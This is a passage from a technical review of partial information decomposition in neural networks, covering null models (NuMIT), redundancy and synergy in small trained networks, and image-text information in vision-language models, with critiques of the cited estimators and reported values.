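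An atom far outside the range for random projections shows that the network's coordinates are unusual. The activation function or the initial weights may be the cause, so attributing the difference to training also requires a comparison with the untrained network.

### Why dividing by the total is not enough

Joint information often differs between trained and untrained networks, between layers, and between models. Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2025) show in *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems* that correcting for this by dividing each atom by the joint information and comparing the shares can mislead, even in a simple linear system.

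Their example has two sources with variance 20 and a correlation of 0.5, and a target that is half of each source plus noise. Increasing only the noise gives these MMI atoms in bits:

| Noise variance | Joint information | R | S | Share of synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.88 | 1.12 | 56% |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 35% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 26% |

The target combines the sources in the same way throughout, but the dominant atom changes from synergy to redundancy. Someone comparing two networks could mistake a difference in noise for a difference in how they combine information.

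Liardi and colleagues generated 10,000 random systems with a joint information of 1.4 bits, and unique information dominated in most of them. In another 10,000 with 4.3 bits, synergy dominated. This fits the rotation example, in which synergy grew without limit as the noise disappeared.

### NuMIT step by step

The paper's alternative, Null Models for Information Theory (NuMIT), compares an atom with the same atom in random systems that have the same joint information. For Gaussian variables, it works as follows:

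1. Calculate the joint information and the atoms of the observed system.
2. Generate a random system with the same dimensions, in which the target is a weighted sum of the sources plus noise. The weights come from a Gaussian distribution and the covariances from Wishart distributions.
3. Adjust the strength of the noise until the random system has the observed joint information, then calculate its atoms.
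4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and find the fraction of random systems in which the atom is smaller than the observed one.

A synergy value of 0.9 means the observed system has more synergy than 90% of the random ones. In the example with increasing noise, the NuMIT values of redundancy and synergy stay constant.

Liardi and colleagues also tested whether NuMIT follows known changes in a system. In one test, the target depended almost entirely on X2, so X1 could provide redundant information only by being correlated with X2. As this correlation rose from 0 to 1, the NuMIT value of redundancy rose almost in proportion. Redundancy as a share of the joint information rose slowly at first, then sharply once the correlation passed about 0.7.

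Systems designed to be mainly redundant, unique or synergistic had values close to 1 for the intended atom at every noise level. A version for binary variables, which compares against random logic gates, also gave the expected results. These tests show that NuMIT can identify clear cases, but they use the same simple kinds of system as the null model.

### A reversed result in brain recordings

Liardi and colleagues then applied NuMIT to magnetic recordings of brain activity in people who had taken LSD (15 people), ketamine (19) or psilocybin (14). Each person also had a placebo session. They repeatedly chose ten of 90 brain regions at random and split them into two groups of five. The past activity of each group was a source, and the future activity of all ten regions was the target.

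| Measure of synergy | Change under the drugs |
|---|---|
| Bits | Lower for all three drugs |
| Share of joint information | Mostly no significant change, and inconsistent between drugs |
| NuMIT value | Higher for all three drugs |

Joint information fell under all three drugs, which explains why every atom fell in bits. The NuMIT result means that synergy fell less than expected from that drop. Both are true, but a paper that reported only the fall in bits could give the opposite impression of the drugs' effects from one that reported only the NuMIT result.

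Sampling bias is unlikely to explain the reversal. Each fit used 20,000 time points for ten regions (50 two-second recordings at 200 measurements per second), although neighbouring points are not independent.

The choice of redundancy measure is a more serious concern, because the main analysis used MMI with a ten-dimensional target. *Partial Information Decomposition via Deficiency for Multivariate Gaussians* (Venkatesh and Schamberg, 2021) shows that MMI and BROJA, which agree for scalar targets, do not agree in general for vector targets. However, Liardi and colleagues also found higher NuMIT synergy for all three drugs with two other measures, DEP and CCS, so the main finding doesn't depend on MMI alone.

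NuMIT also made the measures agree better about individual people. Across individuals, the correlation between a drug's effect on synergy under MMI and its effect under CCS rose from 0.07 with shares to 0.69 with NuMIT for LSD, from 0.22 to 0.74 for ketamine, and from −0.44 to 0.79 for psilocybin. Between MMI and DEP, however, the correlation for psilocybin fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.58. MMI and CCS also agreed much less in the model that pooled all three drugs, where the correlation was −0.10 with shares and 0.11 with NuMIT.

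### What a high NuMIT value means

NuMIT values are meant for comparing systems and are not significant in absolute terms. Liardi and colleagues say this in the appendix of the NuMIT paper, although the abstract describes the method as a significance test. The values depend on how the random systems are made, so a value of 0.95 is not equivalent to a p-value of 0.05. Drawing the weights from a uniform distribution instead of a Gaussian one changed the NuMIT value of synergy slightly, though the difference between two example systems stayed the same.

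Random systems can also be so unlike the real one that the comparison is useless. If every layer of a network has more redundancy than all the random systems, every layer gets a value of 1 and the differences between layers disappear. For the brain recordings, Liardi and colleagues also built null models from the weights fitted to each person's data, rescaled to match the joint information. The results were consistent with the original ones, which is better evidence than the fully random comparison alone.

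Atoms near zero need separate treatment because many random systems can have an atom of exactly zero, and NuMIT places an observed zero in the middle of those systems. An atom that rises from zero to a tiny positive value therefore jumps above all of them. Liardi and colleagues saw such a jump in synergy under DEP and recommend caution when atoms are near zero.

Applying NuMIT to embeddings raises further problems. The null systems must have the same dimensions as the embeddings, because sources with more dimensions have, on average, more redundancy and synergy and less unique information. NuMIT matches the null systems to the observed joint information, so the researcher must first correct any sampling bias that inflates it. The published versions cover Gaussian variables, linear time series and small logic gates, but not a class label as the target with continuous embeddings as sources.

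For a suitable target, such as a later activation, it may be most useful to compare the NuMIT values of a trained and an untrained network. A higher value for synergy in the trained network would show that training increased synergy beyond what the change in joint information would explain. Showing that the network uses the synergistic information would still require an intervention.

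## Atoms between neurons in small trained networks

Atoms are easiest to check in small networks, where researchers can train many copies, decompose a whole layer or every pair of neurons, and then remove neurons to see how performance changes. Several such studies use MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images.

### Two phases of training in generative networks

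Tax, Mediano and Shanahan (2017), in *The Partial Information Decomposition of Generative Neural Network Models*, trained 100 restricted Boltzmann machines on MNIST. Each has one layer of hidden neurons and learns the joint probabilities of images and labels. A hidden neuron is either on or off, so it can carry at most 1 bit. Its state is random, with probabilities that depend on its inputs.

The sources were pairs of the 20 hidden neurons, and the target was the digit. Tax and colleagues calculated the atoms with I_min, corrected them by shuffle subtraction, and averaged over pairs. Redundancy dominated early in training, but unique information later overtook it. They interpreted this shift as neurons specialising. Synergy rose throughout. Partway through training, about half the neurons began to lose information about the digit, although the network as a whole kept improving. Tax and colleagues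 had no firm explanation for this.

The two phases do not depend on I_min, because BROJA and another measure gave qualitatively the same results. But the point at which unique information overtakes redundancy depends partly on how the atoms are counted, because the paper adds the unique information of both neurons and compares the sum with a single redundancy atom. The hidden neurons in this type of network also receive the label as an input, and the paper doesn't specify whether the true label was present when the activations were recorded. If it was, some of the information came directly from the label rather than the image.

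Tax and colleagues also compared fully trained networks with 20 to 500 hidden neurons. The error rate fell from about 20% to 5% as the networks grew, but each neuron carried less information about the digit. The larger the group of neurons, the larger the network in which synergy peaked as a share of the group's information. That share was about a fifth for pairs and no more than about 2% for groups of ten. This synergy includes only information that requires every neuron in the group, so a group of ten could still have plenty of synergy among its pairs and triples.

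### Representational complexity

Averaging over pairs misses information that only larger groups provide. *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* (Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by decomposing whole layers of five neurons into all 7,579 atoms. It summarises the result in one number, representational complexity.

Each atom has a degree of synergy, m, which is the size of the smallest group in its label. The degree is 1 for {1}{23}, because source 1 is enough, 2 for {12}{13} and 3 for {123}. Representational complexity is the average degree, weighted by the size of the atoms:

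C = Σ (atom × m) / I(T;X1,…,Xn)

C = 1 means that all the information is available from single neurons. If all of it requires the whole layer, C equals the number of neurons. With two sources, only synergy has degree 2, so the formula becomes

C = 1 + S / I(T;X1,X2)

C therefore depends on the redundancy measure. In the earlier three-class system, with one unit for cats and one for dogs, C is 1 under BROJA, 1.09 under shared exclusions, 1.21 under I_min and 1.42 under MMI.

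Ehrlich and colleagues use shared exclusions, which makes C harder to interpret as a number of neurons. For the exclusive-or of two binary neurons, an observer needs both neurons to learn anything about the target, but shared exclusions gives only 0.415 bits of synergy, so C is 1.42. Ehrlich and colleagues report C = 1.89 when each neuron has eight levels and the target is the exclusive-or of whether each activation is high or low. C differs between the two cases even though the logical function is the same, so values of C from networks with different numbers of activation levels are not directly comparable.

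### Complexity over layers and training

The main network had seven layers, three of them with five neurons each. Every neuron had eight activation levels, which kept the information finite. Ehrlich and colleagues trained 20 copies and calculated C from the training images, with the digit as the target. C fell during training and was lower in later layers.

A repeat of the experiment used an output layer that encoded the digit in binary instead of using one neuron per digit. The binary output has C = 1.46, but the hidden layers ended up below this, so they were not simply reproducing the output format. In a larger network trained on CIFAR-10, C stayed roughly level for the first ten passes through the data and then fell close to 1 in two five-neuron layers.

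The fall in C during training may be an artifact of the finite dataset. Five neurons with eight levels each have 32,768 possible activation patterns. An untrained layer might spread the 60,000 training images so thinly over these patterns that the full pattern nearly determines the label, while each neuron alone gives little information about it. C would then start high and fall as training brings images of the same class together. Calculating C for the untrained network with randomly assigned labels would show how much of the initial value comes from this effect.

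### The shuffled-label experiment

Ehrlich and colleagues also trained the network on MNIST images with randomly assigned labels, which it could learn only by memorising them. C peaked at around 200 passes through the data, as training accuracy rose. C then fell for the training images but stayed much higher for the test images, which also had random labels. With the correct labels, C was also higher for test images late in training, but the gap was smaller. Ehrlich and colleagues suggest that C might help researchers study overfitting, but they draw no firm conclusion.

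Sampling bias could produce the gap with random labels. Nothing in a test image can predict its random label, so the true mutual information is zero and C is undefined, as the paper's own definition implies. Any information in the test set is there by chance. If each neuron used its eight levels equally often, the leading term of the bias for 10,000 images and ten classes would be:

| Neurons observed together | Information by chance |
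|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 bits |
| 2 | 0.04 bits |
| 3 | 0.33 bits |

Most of this chance information requires at least three neurons, so C would be high even if the network had learned nothing unusual. The gap with correct labels may have a similar cause, because the test set is only a sixth the size of the training set. Calculating C from 10,000 randomly chosen training images would make the comparison fairer.

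On the training images, C fell even though the labels had no pattern to learn, so low complexity on training data is not evidence that a network will perform well on new data.

### Dropout and the removal of neurons

*Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (Proca, Rosas and colleagues, 2024) studies how atoms change with the task. The sources are usually a pair of neurons, and the target is the whole next layer. The paper uses MMI, repeats the binned analyses with I_min, and divides each atom by the pair's joint information about the target.

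The first networks had two hidden layers of ten neurons and learned either to copy one of two input bits or to compute the exclusive-or of both. Some were trained with dropout, which turns off random neurons at each training step. Dropout increased the share of redundant information in the hidden layers for both tasks. Other ways of binning the activations gave similar results.

This agrees with the sharp fall in vulnerability that Gutknecht and colleagues found with a form of dropout. Their result doesn't depend on a redundancy measure, so the two studies together are good evidence that dropout makes neurons repeat information.

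Proca and colleagues then removed neurons from the trained networks in order of their average synergy with the rest of the layer. Removing the most synergistic neurons first reduced performance more than removing the least synergistic ones first, especially for exclusive-or. Networks trained with dropout to copy a bit could lose more than half their neurons before performance fell.

The experiment shows that the ranking is useful, but not that synergy makes a neuron important. A neuron that is off for every input carries no information, so MMI gives it no synergy with any other neuron, and removing it changes nothing. Such neurons are common in ReLU networks like these. A stronger test would compare neurons that carry equal information about the next layer but differ in synergy.

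### Synergy in networks that learn several tasks

The paper's main claim is that synergy helps networks combine information for several tasks. In one experiment, agents in a simulated 3D environment had to move forwards or backwards to find a reward. The types of barrier around an agent represented bits, and the correct direction was the exclusive-or of those bits. The inputs' synergistic information about the first layer rose when training moved from two bits to three, even though the agents never fully learned the three-bit task. It did not rise significantly when the agents only had to travel further.

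A second experiment used recurrent networks, which feed their hidden activations back in at the next time step. Each network had ten hidden neurons and learned two tasks of deciding which of two signals was stronger. The signals arrived through one of two sets of inputs, called modalities. Some networks learned the two tasks together and others one after the other.

| Tasks in the pair | Learned together | Learned one after the other |
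|---|---|---|
| Same modality | Similar synergy and accuracy | Similar synergy and accuracy |
| Different modalities | Higher synergy and accuracy | Lower synergy, with some forgetting of the first task |

Proca and colleagues conclude that synergy supports the flexible use of different sources of information. But MMI would also give these results if the networks simply encoded more inputs. As in the earlier example of two independent bits, a layer that copies two input bits without combining them has 1 bit of synergy under MMI and none under BROJA. If it copies only one of them, synergy is zero under both measures.

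A network that has forgotten a task may no longer encode one modality, which would reduce its MMI synergy. An agent that learns to respond to a third barrier encodes an extra bit, which would increase it. Repeating the analysis with I_min cannot rule out this explanation, because I_min gives the copied bits the same synergy. The results are good evidence that MMI synergy changes with the range of inputs a network uses, but weaker evidence that the network integrates those inputs.

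### Redundancy in the first layer and synergy in the last

In *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*, Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia (2022) used O-information, which is negative when synergy outweighs redundancy. They trained 20 networks on MNIST, each with three hidden layers of 20 neurons and at least 96% accuracy.

In each layer, they searched for the groups of neurons that had the highest and lowest O-information when combined with the label. They tested every group of six, then added neurons one at a time, choosing the best at each step. Redundancy dominated the first layer and synergy the last. They suggest that early neurons detect general features, such as edges, while later neurons respond to features of particular classes.

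Clauw and colleagues tested whether the synergistic neurons mattered by resetting them to their initial weights and retraining them with the other neurons frozen. Accuracy fell less than when they chose neurons at random or by each neuron's own information about the label. But they did not compare the synergistic groups with the most redundant ones. Their method may also have worked by avoiding near-duplicates, which a ranking of individual neurons can easily select together.

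Clauw and colleagues write that their result seems to contradict work by Liu, Amjad and Geiger, who concluded that the last layers contain redundant information. They attribute the difference to the earlier work's use of pairwise mutual information, which cannot separate redundancy from synergy. Their result also appears to conflict with studies that do more than compare pairs:

| Study | Sources or group | Target | Measure | Change with depth |
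|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ehrlich and colleagues | All 5 neurons in a layer | Digit | Complexity under shared exclusions | Complexity falls |
| Gutknecht and colleagues | All 5 neurons in a layer | Digit | Average degree of redundancy | Higher after the first of three layers |
| Proca and colleagues | Pairs of inputs or neurons | Next layer | MMI and I_min | Synergy highest from the input to the first layer |
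| Clauw and colleagues | Selected groups of 6 or more, with the label | None | O-information | Redundancy first, synergy last |

Proca and colleagues call their result for depth preliminary, because they did not control for the different sizes of the layers.

### What could explain the disagreement

The way the groups were chosen probably matters more than their size, because groups of six are close in size to layers of five. Clauw and colleagues looked for the most extreme of the 38,760 groups of six in each layer, while Ehrlich and colleagues averaged over the whole layer. A layer of 20 neurons can contain both a highly synergistic group and a highly redundant one.

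The trend with depth depends on the choice of measure. Ehrlich and colleagues also applied a measure proposed by Reing and colleagues to the same networks. This measure compares how much uncertainty about the label remains, on average, after observing groups of neurons of different sizes. Its value fell early in training but did not fall consistently from layer to layer. O-information differs even more because it has no target, so its positive value in the first layer could come from neurons that merely copy one another.

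The estimator could explain the negative values in the last layer. Clauw and colleagues used a Gaussian copula, which replaces each variable with a Gaussian variable of the same rank order and then applies the Gaussian formula. This suits continuous activations, but the order of the digits 0 to 9 has nothing to do with how similar they look. The paper describes ways of treating the label as a category for the methods it compares with O-information, but not for O-information itself.

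For example, suppose one neuron is on only for the digit 0 and another only for 9. With the label as a category, the O-information of the two neurons and the label is +0.016 bits, which indicates redundancy. With the label as a number, the Gaussian formula gives −0.028 bits, which indicates synergy. The sign changes because the two neurons now look like separate contributions to a sum.

If the label was ranked as a number, neurons that became better at detecting particular digits could appear more synergistic. Even if it was not, the proposed explanation, class-specific features, is doubtful. O-information is never negative when each neuron's response depends only on the class and independent noise, so negative values need another cause, such as dependence between neurons within a class.

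I suspect that the estimator and the choice of groups explain more of the disagreement than any real difference between the networks. Calculating both complexity and O-information for the same quantised networks, with the label treated as a category, would test this directly.

### Networks trained on atoms

In the infomorphic networks of Makkeh and colleagues, atoms about a neuron's own output T serve as its training goal. The output is randomly either 1 or −1, with probabilities set by the inputs, and the goal is a weighted sum of the atoms and the randomness left in the output:

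G = a·R + b·U1 + c·U2 + d·S + e·H(T|X1,X2)

The researcher chooses the weights a to e, and the neuron adjusts its connections to increase G. This adjustment requires a measure that changes smoothly with the probabilities, so Makkeh and colleagues use shared exclusions.

To learn a classification task, a neuron can receive the image as one source and the correct label as the other. Rewarding redundancy then encourages it to output information found in both the image and the label. But if every neuron is trained this way, they tend to learn the same thing. Makkeh and colleagues avoided this by giving each neuron a different part of the label.

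*What Should a Neuron Aim For?* (Schneider, Neuhaus and colleagues, 2024) adds a third source, the outputs of other neurons in the same layer. The goal then has 19 terms, one for each of the 18 atoms and one for the remaining randomness. If F is the input from the previous layer, C the label and L the other neurons, the natural atom to reward is {F}{C}, the information that the input and the label both provide but the other neurons do not. The label is available only during training.

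Schneider and colleagues report that these networks perform about as well as networks trained with backpropagation, the standard method, which adjusts all the weights to reduce the output error. This is strong evidence that PID atoms can express useful goals for individual neurons.

A high value of {F}{C} is expected in a network trained to maximise it, so it is not evidence that atoms correctly describe an ordinary network. Neurons trained with backpropagation may work differently. Training also requires a less accurate estimate than describing a network does. An estimate that is always 0.1 bits too high can still move the weights in the right direction, but it would make a neuron with no redundancy appear to have some.

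## Atoms between image and text in vision-language models

A vision-language model converts an image and a written question into two sets of embeddings, and a language model uses both to produce an answer. The two sets are natural sources for PID, and the main studies estimate the atoms from the answers a model gives when one input is missing.

### Twenty-six models on four datasets

Xiu and colleagues studied 26 open models from 11 families, with 0.5 to 90 billion parameters. The two sources are the average image-token embedding and the average text-token embedding, and the target is the model's choice among the listed answers.

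For each question, they recorded the model's answer probabilities with both inputs, with only the image, and with only the text. They removed an input by replacing its embeddings with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and variance in each dimension. They then used BATCH, a neural-network estimator, to estimate the BROJA atoms from the averaged embeddings and the three sets of predictions.

Redundancy and vision-unique information were usually small, so the main findings concern synergy and text-unique information. The table gives rank correlations across the 26 models:

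| Dataset | Synergy and accuracy | Text-unique information and accuracy | Synergy and accuracy lost without the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench (general visual reasoning) | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| POPE (whether an object is present) | 0.74 | −0.01 | 0.74 |
| Reefknot (relations between objects) | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| PMC-VQA (medical images) | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

The paper first finds that the datasets fall into two regimes. On MMBench and POPE, which it calls synergy-driven, synergy makes up a large share of the information and more synergistic models are more accurate. On Reefknot and PMC-VQA, which are knowledge-driven, text-unique information makes up a larger share and synergy predicts accuracy less well.

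Model families also differed consistently. The InternVL and Qwen families had more synergy in both regimes, while Gemma 3 and Cambrian had more text-unique information.

The last column counts correct answers, which the atoms do not, so it is a test outside the decomposition. The test is not fully independent, because the synergy estimate already depends on how predictions change when noise replaces the image. Models that rely on the image should therefore do badly on both.

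### Answer letters can create synergy

Part of the synergy may come from the multiple-choice format. Suppose a picture shows a red or a green car, and the options "red" and "green" appear in random order as A and B. A model that reads the colour from the picture must use the text to find the matching letter. The letter is the exclusive-or of colour and option order, so image and text carry 1 bit of synergy about it. If the target were the word "red" or "green", the same behaviour would give 1 bit of vision-unique information.

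This would also explain why vision-unique information is so small. Without the text, a model receives neither the question nor the options, so it has no basis for choosing a letter.

### Predictions with one input removed

The PID equations require a specific kind of single-source prediction. The probability of answer t given image x1 must be the average of the model's normal predictions over the texts x2 that occur with that image:

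p(t|x1) = Σ p(x2|x1) p(t|x1,x2)

A model that receives noise instead of text won't necessarily produce this average. Noise is an unfamiliar input, so the model may always give the same answer or assign every answer equal probability.

The effect on the atoms can be large. Suppose a model always names the colour in a picture, which is red or green with equal probability, whatever the wording of the question. Its answers have 1 bit of vision-unique information. Now suppose that it gives both colours equal probability when noise replaces the text:

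| Single-source predictions | I(T;X1) | I(T;X2) | I(T;X1,X2) | Resulting atom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True averages | 1 | 0 | 1 | Vision-unique, 1 bit |
| Noise runs, undecided without the image | 0 | 0 | 1 | Synergy, 1 bit |
| Noise runs, always "red" without the image | 0 | 1 | 1 | Text-unique, 1 bit |

The last row looks odd because an answer that never varies cannot carry information about anything. It gets 1 bit because of how the estimate works. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, give the formula for their version of the method. It compares each text-only prediction with the average prediction from both inputs, p̂(t):

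I(T;X2) ≈ average of Σ p(t|x2) log2 [p(t|x2) / p̂(t)]

This equals the information in the text-only predictions plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their average and p̂. The divergence should be zero. When it is not, it inflates the estimate, so a model that strongly prefers one letter can appear to rely on language.

Xiu and colleagues also use an average answer distribution but don't specify which predictions they average. They report 1.864 bits of text-unique information for the model Gemma3-4B on PMC-VQA, where four answer options allow at most 2 bits. If accurate, this value would mean that the text alone almost determines the model's answer. A fixed preference for one letter could produce a similar figure, so it would be useful to check the distribution of text-only answers.

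One of the paper's MMBench examples shows the mismatch. Asked to identify Massachusetts on a map, a Gemma model answers correctly, but its prediction from the text alone favours Vermont. The paper's interpretation is that the image overrides a strong language prior. That may be right, but text-unique information is supposed to be about the answer the model actually gives, and the text-only prediction favours a different answer.

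In a Reefknot example with four options, the atoms printed for Gemma3-4B add up to 2.44 bits and those for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 2.23 bits. Atoms averaged over a dataset of four-option questions could not add up to more than 2 bits. The paper doesn't specify whether the printed values are averages or values for the single question.

The choice of embeddings hardly matters. Using the last hidden state or the maximum instead of the average left text-unique information on PMC-VQA unchanged to three decimal places in all four models tested. Xiu and colleagues treat this as evidence of robustness. It also suggests that the atoms depend almost entirely on the three sets of predictions. If the image-only predictions carry no information, redundancy and vision-unique information must be zero, and text-unique information equals I(T;X2) whatever the embeddings contain.

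The paper acknowledges that its single-input predictions are approximate. Averaging the model's predictions for each question over many different images would be more consistent. The equations would then hold exactly for the new question-image pairs, although many of the questions would make little sense for their images.

### Low-confidence answers and training

When a model gives the listed options a combined score below 0.3, Xiu and colleagues replace its prediction with equal probabilities. This stops a tiny preference among unlikely answers from looking like confidence. It also removes all information from the predictions of models that don't answer with a letter.

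InstructBLIP and Fuyu, two older models, often reply in free text, which lowers their accuracy because the paper counts an answer as correct only if its first token is the right letter. Failure to follow the format can lower both synergy and accuracy, which would contribute to the correlation between them. Repeating the analysis without these models would show how much this contributes.

Xiu and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 in its two standard stages. The first stage trains only the component that connects the image encoder to the language model, and all atoms stayed near zero. The second stage, visual instruction tuning, also trains the language model. During this stage, synergy became the largest atom in the 7-billion-parameter model, while text-unique information became the largest in the 13-billion-parameter model.

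The paper concludes that models learn fusion mainly during visual instruction tuning, the second training stage. But text-unique information was also near zero in the first stage, although the language model had already been trained on text. Perhaps the models learned to answer with a letter in the second stage, which would raise every atom that the confidence rule had suppressed. The paper found that varying the rule's threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 had little effect, but it tested this only on four finished models.

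### The model's answers and open-ended questions

Because the target is the model's own answer, a model that always confused left with right would have the same atoms as one that never did. The correlations with accuracy found in these models and datasets therefore need not hold in others.

BATCH needs a limited number of possible answers, so Xiu and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions. They considered including open-ended answers by clustering them or by training an extra network to project the model's embeddings into preset categories. They rejected both methods because the atoms would depend on the settings of the added step, and it would be unclear whether the atoms described the model or the mapping.

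The atoms can depend on how a model's replies are clustered. Suppose the image determines which colour the model names, and the wording of the question determines whether it replies with one word or a full sentence. Clustering the replies by meaning gives 1 bit of vision-unique information, while clustering the same replies by length gives 1 bit of text-unique information.

### A layer-by-layer study

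*How Vision Becomes Language* (Wu, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) estimates the atoms at each of the 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B. The sources are that layer's average embedding of the image tokens and its average embedding of the question tokens. The questions cover six tasks, with at least 900 per task, and the models answered all of them correctly.

The method reduces each source with PCA, uses normalising flows to make the data approximately Gaussian, and calculates the atoms with a minimum rule for redundancy. Vision-unique information peaked in the first layers and then declined. Language-unique information rose sharply from about layer 19 and made up 82% of the total at the end. The paper calls this pattern modal transduction, meaning that the model moves visual evidence into the question tokens and finishes its reasoning there.

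With 16, 32 or 64 principal components, the atoms kept the same order at the last layer and their curves had similar turning points. The average correlation between the two models' curves was 0.96. However, both sets of curves came from the same estimation method, so an error in that method could produce the same curves for both models.

The values themselves are hard to accept. These are final-layer results for LLaVA-1.5-7B in bits:

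| Task | R | Vision-unique | Language-unique | S | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a category | 7.74 | 5.31 | 15.40 | 3.54 | 31.99 |
| Choosing a spatial relation | 0.13 | 0.50 | 18.83 | 0.65 | 20.11 |
| Average of six tasks | 1.55 | 1.40 | 18.05 | 1.28 | 22.28 |

The experiments take the task label as the target, while the appendix uses the model's score for the correct answer. If the target is a label, its entropy over 900 questions is at most 9.8 bits, even if every answer is different. If the target is a score, 20 bits under the Gaussian formula would mean predicting it to within about a millionth of its standard deviation. With 64 components per source and 900 samples, ordinary regression bias would add only about 0.1 bits for a single-number target, which is far too little to explain the 20 bits.

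The flows may be responsible, because the appendix describes them as transforming each source together with the target, and mutual information is guaranteed to stay the same only when each variable is transformed separately. The atoms also break the paper's minimum rule, which sets the weaker source's unique information to zero, since both unique atoms are well above zero in the first row. The paper reports synergy as below 2% of the total, but the values in its table give 5.7% on average and more than 2% in every task.

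### Blocking the path from image to question

Wu and colleagues then tested the transduction account by blocking attention between the image and question tokens in every layer of LLaVA-1.6, which kept visual information from reaching the question tokens. They predicted that vision-unique information, synergy and total information would rise. All three rose in two of the six tasks, spatial relations and logical selection. The total fell slightly in the two tasks with the most redundancy.

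The most revealing result, which the predictions didn't cover, is that language-unique information for spatial relations rose from 21.48 to 23.14 bits after the blocking and still made up 92% of the total. If most of this information had come from the image through the blocked path, it should have fallen. Wu and colleagues interpret the increase as compensation by later layers. A simpler explanation is that the estimate never measured visual information in the question tokens.

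The paper evaluates the intervention only by the change in atoms and reports no accuracy figures, so it does not test the transduction account independently of the decomposition.

### Video, audio and a fixed question

Fang and colleagues repeated the analysis of images and text on 20 models and six benchmarks and found broadly the same patterns as the 26-model study. This is good evidence that the results are reproducible, but weaker evidence that the atoms are correct, because the two studies use the same estimator and mask inputs in a similar way.

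Their main contribution is a decomposition for models that also process video and sound. Video and audio are the sources, and the text stays in place during every run:

I(T;V,A|text) = R + U(video) + U(audio) + S

The model now always sees the question and the options, which removes the problem with answer letters. Vision-unique information is no longer small. On questions about music videos designed to need both sight and sound, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B had 1.42 bits unique to video, 0.65 unique to audio and 0.32 of synergy. The models and questions differ from those in the 26-model study, but we would expect this increase if the earlier format had suppressed vision-unique information.

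Fang and colleagues conclude that these models combine video and audio only weakly and rely more on video. Giving each question the wrong video reduced accuracy more than giving it the wrong audio, which is independent evidence that the models rely more on video.

The audio atom does less well. The table compares it with the accuracy lost, in percentage points, when the audio is removed:

| Model | Audio questions: unique audio | Accuracy lost | Combined questions: unique audio | Accuracy lost |
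|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITA-1.5 7B | 0.59 bits | 26.2 | 0.60 bits | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 0.64 bits | 26.0 | 0.55 bits | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 0.69 bits | 13.1 | 0.65 bits | 4.0 |

VITA-1.5 has almost the same amount of unique audio information for both kinds of question, but without the audio its accuracy falls 16 times as much on one kind as on the other. The audio may change its answers to the combined questions without making them more accurate. Or the audio-only predictions, which again come from a run with noise, may inflate the atom. In either case, unique audio information is a poor measure of how much a model needs the audio to answer correctly.

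### Choosing training examples with atoms

Fang and colleagues also used the estimates to choose training examples for a vision-language model. BATCH calculates each atom as an average over samples, so each sample has its own contribution. These contributions are not true atoms for single samples and can be negative, so Fang and colleagues set negative values to zero and used the results only to rank the samples.

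They gave half weight to examples dominated by text-unique information. Triple weight went to examples that combined little synergy and little text-unique information with high fusion potential, which measures how much more certain the model is with both inputs than with the better single input. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 3,000 MMBench examples and compared other ways of assigning the same weights:

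| Weighting | MMStar accuracy | MMMU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 60.7 | 54.1 |
| All examples equal | 62.0 | 54.0 |
| Random | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| By difficulty | 62.5 | 54.3 |
| By sensitivity to the image | 63.0 | 53.8 |
| PID-guided | 64.3 | 53.5 |

MMStar emphasises visual reasoning, while MMMU depends more on subject knowledge. The gain on MMStar over the best alternative is 1.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 2.4. This result passes an outside test because it measures accuracy on a benchmark that was not used to choose the examples.

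It doesn't show that the atoms were responsible, because none of these comparisons ranks examples by fusion potential alone. Fusion potential is a difference between entropies, so computing it requires no decomposition.

The method's effect also depends on the model. It raised MMStar accuracy by 1.5 points in LLaVA-OneVision-7B compared with equal weighting. In Gemma3-12B, which had little synergy to begin with, accuracy fell by 1.9 points on MMStar and 5.2 points on MMMU.

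### GeoPID: directions instead of probabilities

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOPID*, avoid single-input predictions by looking at the directions that the embeddings occupy. The approach builds on matrix rank, the number of independent directions that a set of vectors spans. At each layer, PCA finds the 64 main directions of the image tokens and the 64 main directions of the text tokens. GeoPID then defines four groups:

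- shared directions, where the image and text directions nearly coincide
- vision-unique directions, which remain after removing the text directions from the image embeddings
- text-unique directions, defined in the same way with the modalities swapped
- synergy directions, which lie outside the 128 main directions of both sets of tokens together

The method projects the embedding of the last input token onto each group and estimates how much information the projection carries about the answer label. For synergy, it subtracts the value obtained when each question is paired with the wrong image.

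These quantities are not PID atoms, because they don't add up to the total information. For questions that require looking at the image, synergy is 3.56 times the total, and the four quantities together are about six times the total.

The atoms' names can also mislead, because separate directions can carry the same information. Suppose the last token's embedding encodes "cat or dog" twice, once along an image direction and once along a text direction at right angles to it. The two copies are fully redundant, but GeoPID would count 1 bit as vision-unique and 1 bit as text-unique.

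Across 22 models, vision-unique information was highest for questions that require looking at the image, as the name suggests. Synergy was no higher for questions that require combining text and image (3.55 times the total) than for those that require only looking (3.56), and it was lower for questions that the text alone can answer (2.24).

### Steering with GeoPID

Researchers can also use GeoPID to modify a model's internal representations. Kim and colleagues multiplied the part of each image token that lies along the vision-unique directions by 1 + α and left the rest unchanged. They chose the layer and α for each model and benchmark using 100 labelled questions, then tested the setting on other questions. Average accuracy over 14 benchmarks rose by 7.63% in relative terms.

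A few models account for most of the gain. When a fixed rule chose the settings from the geometry, three models from the ViGoRL family had mean gains of 45.5, 23.6 and 21.9 points, while the other 19 models had a mean gain of about 0.8 points.

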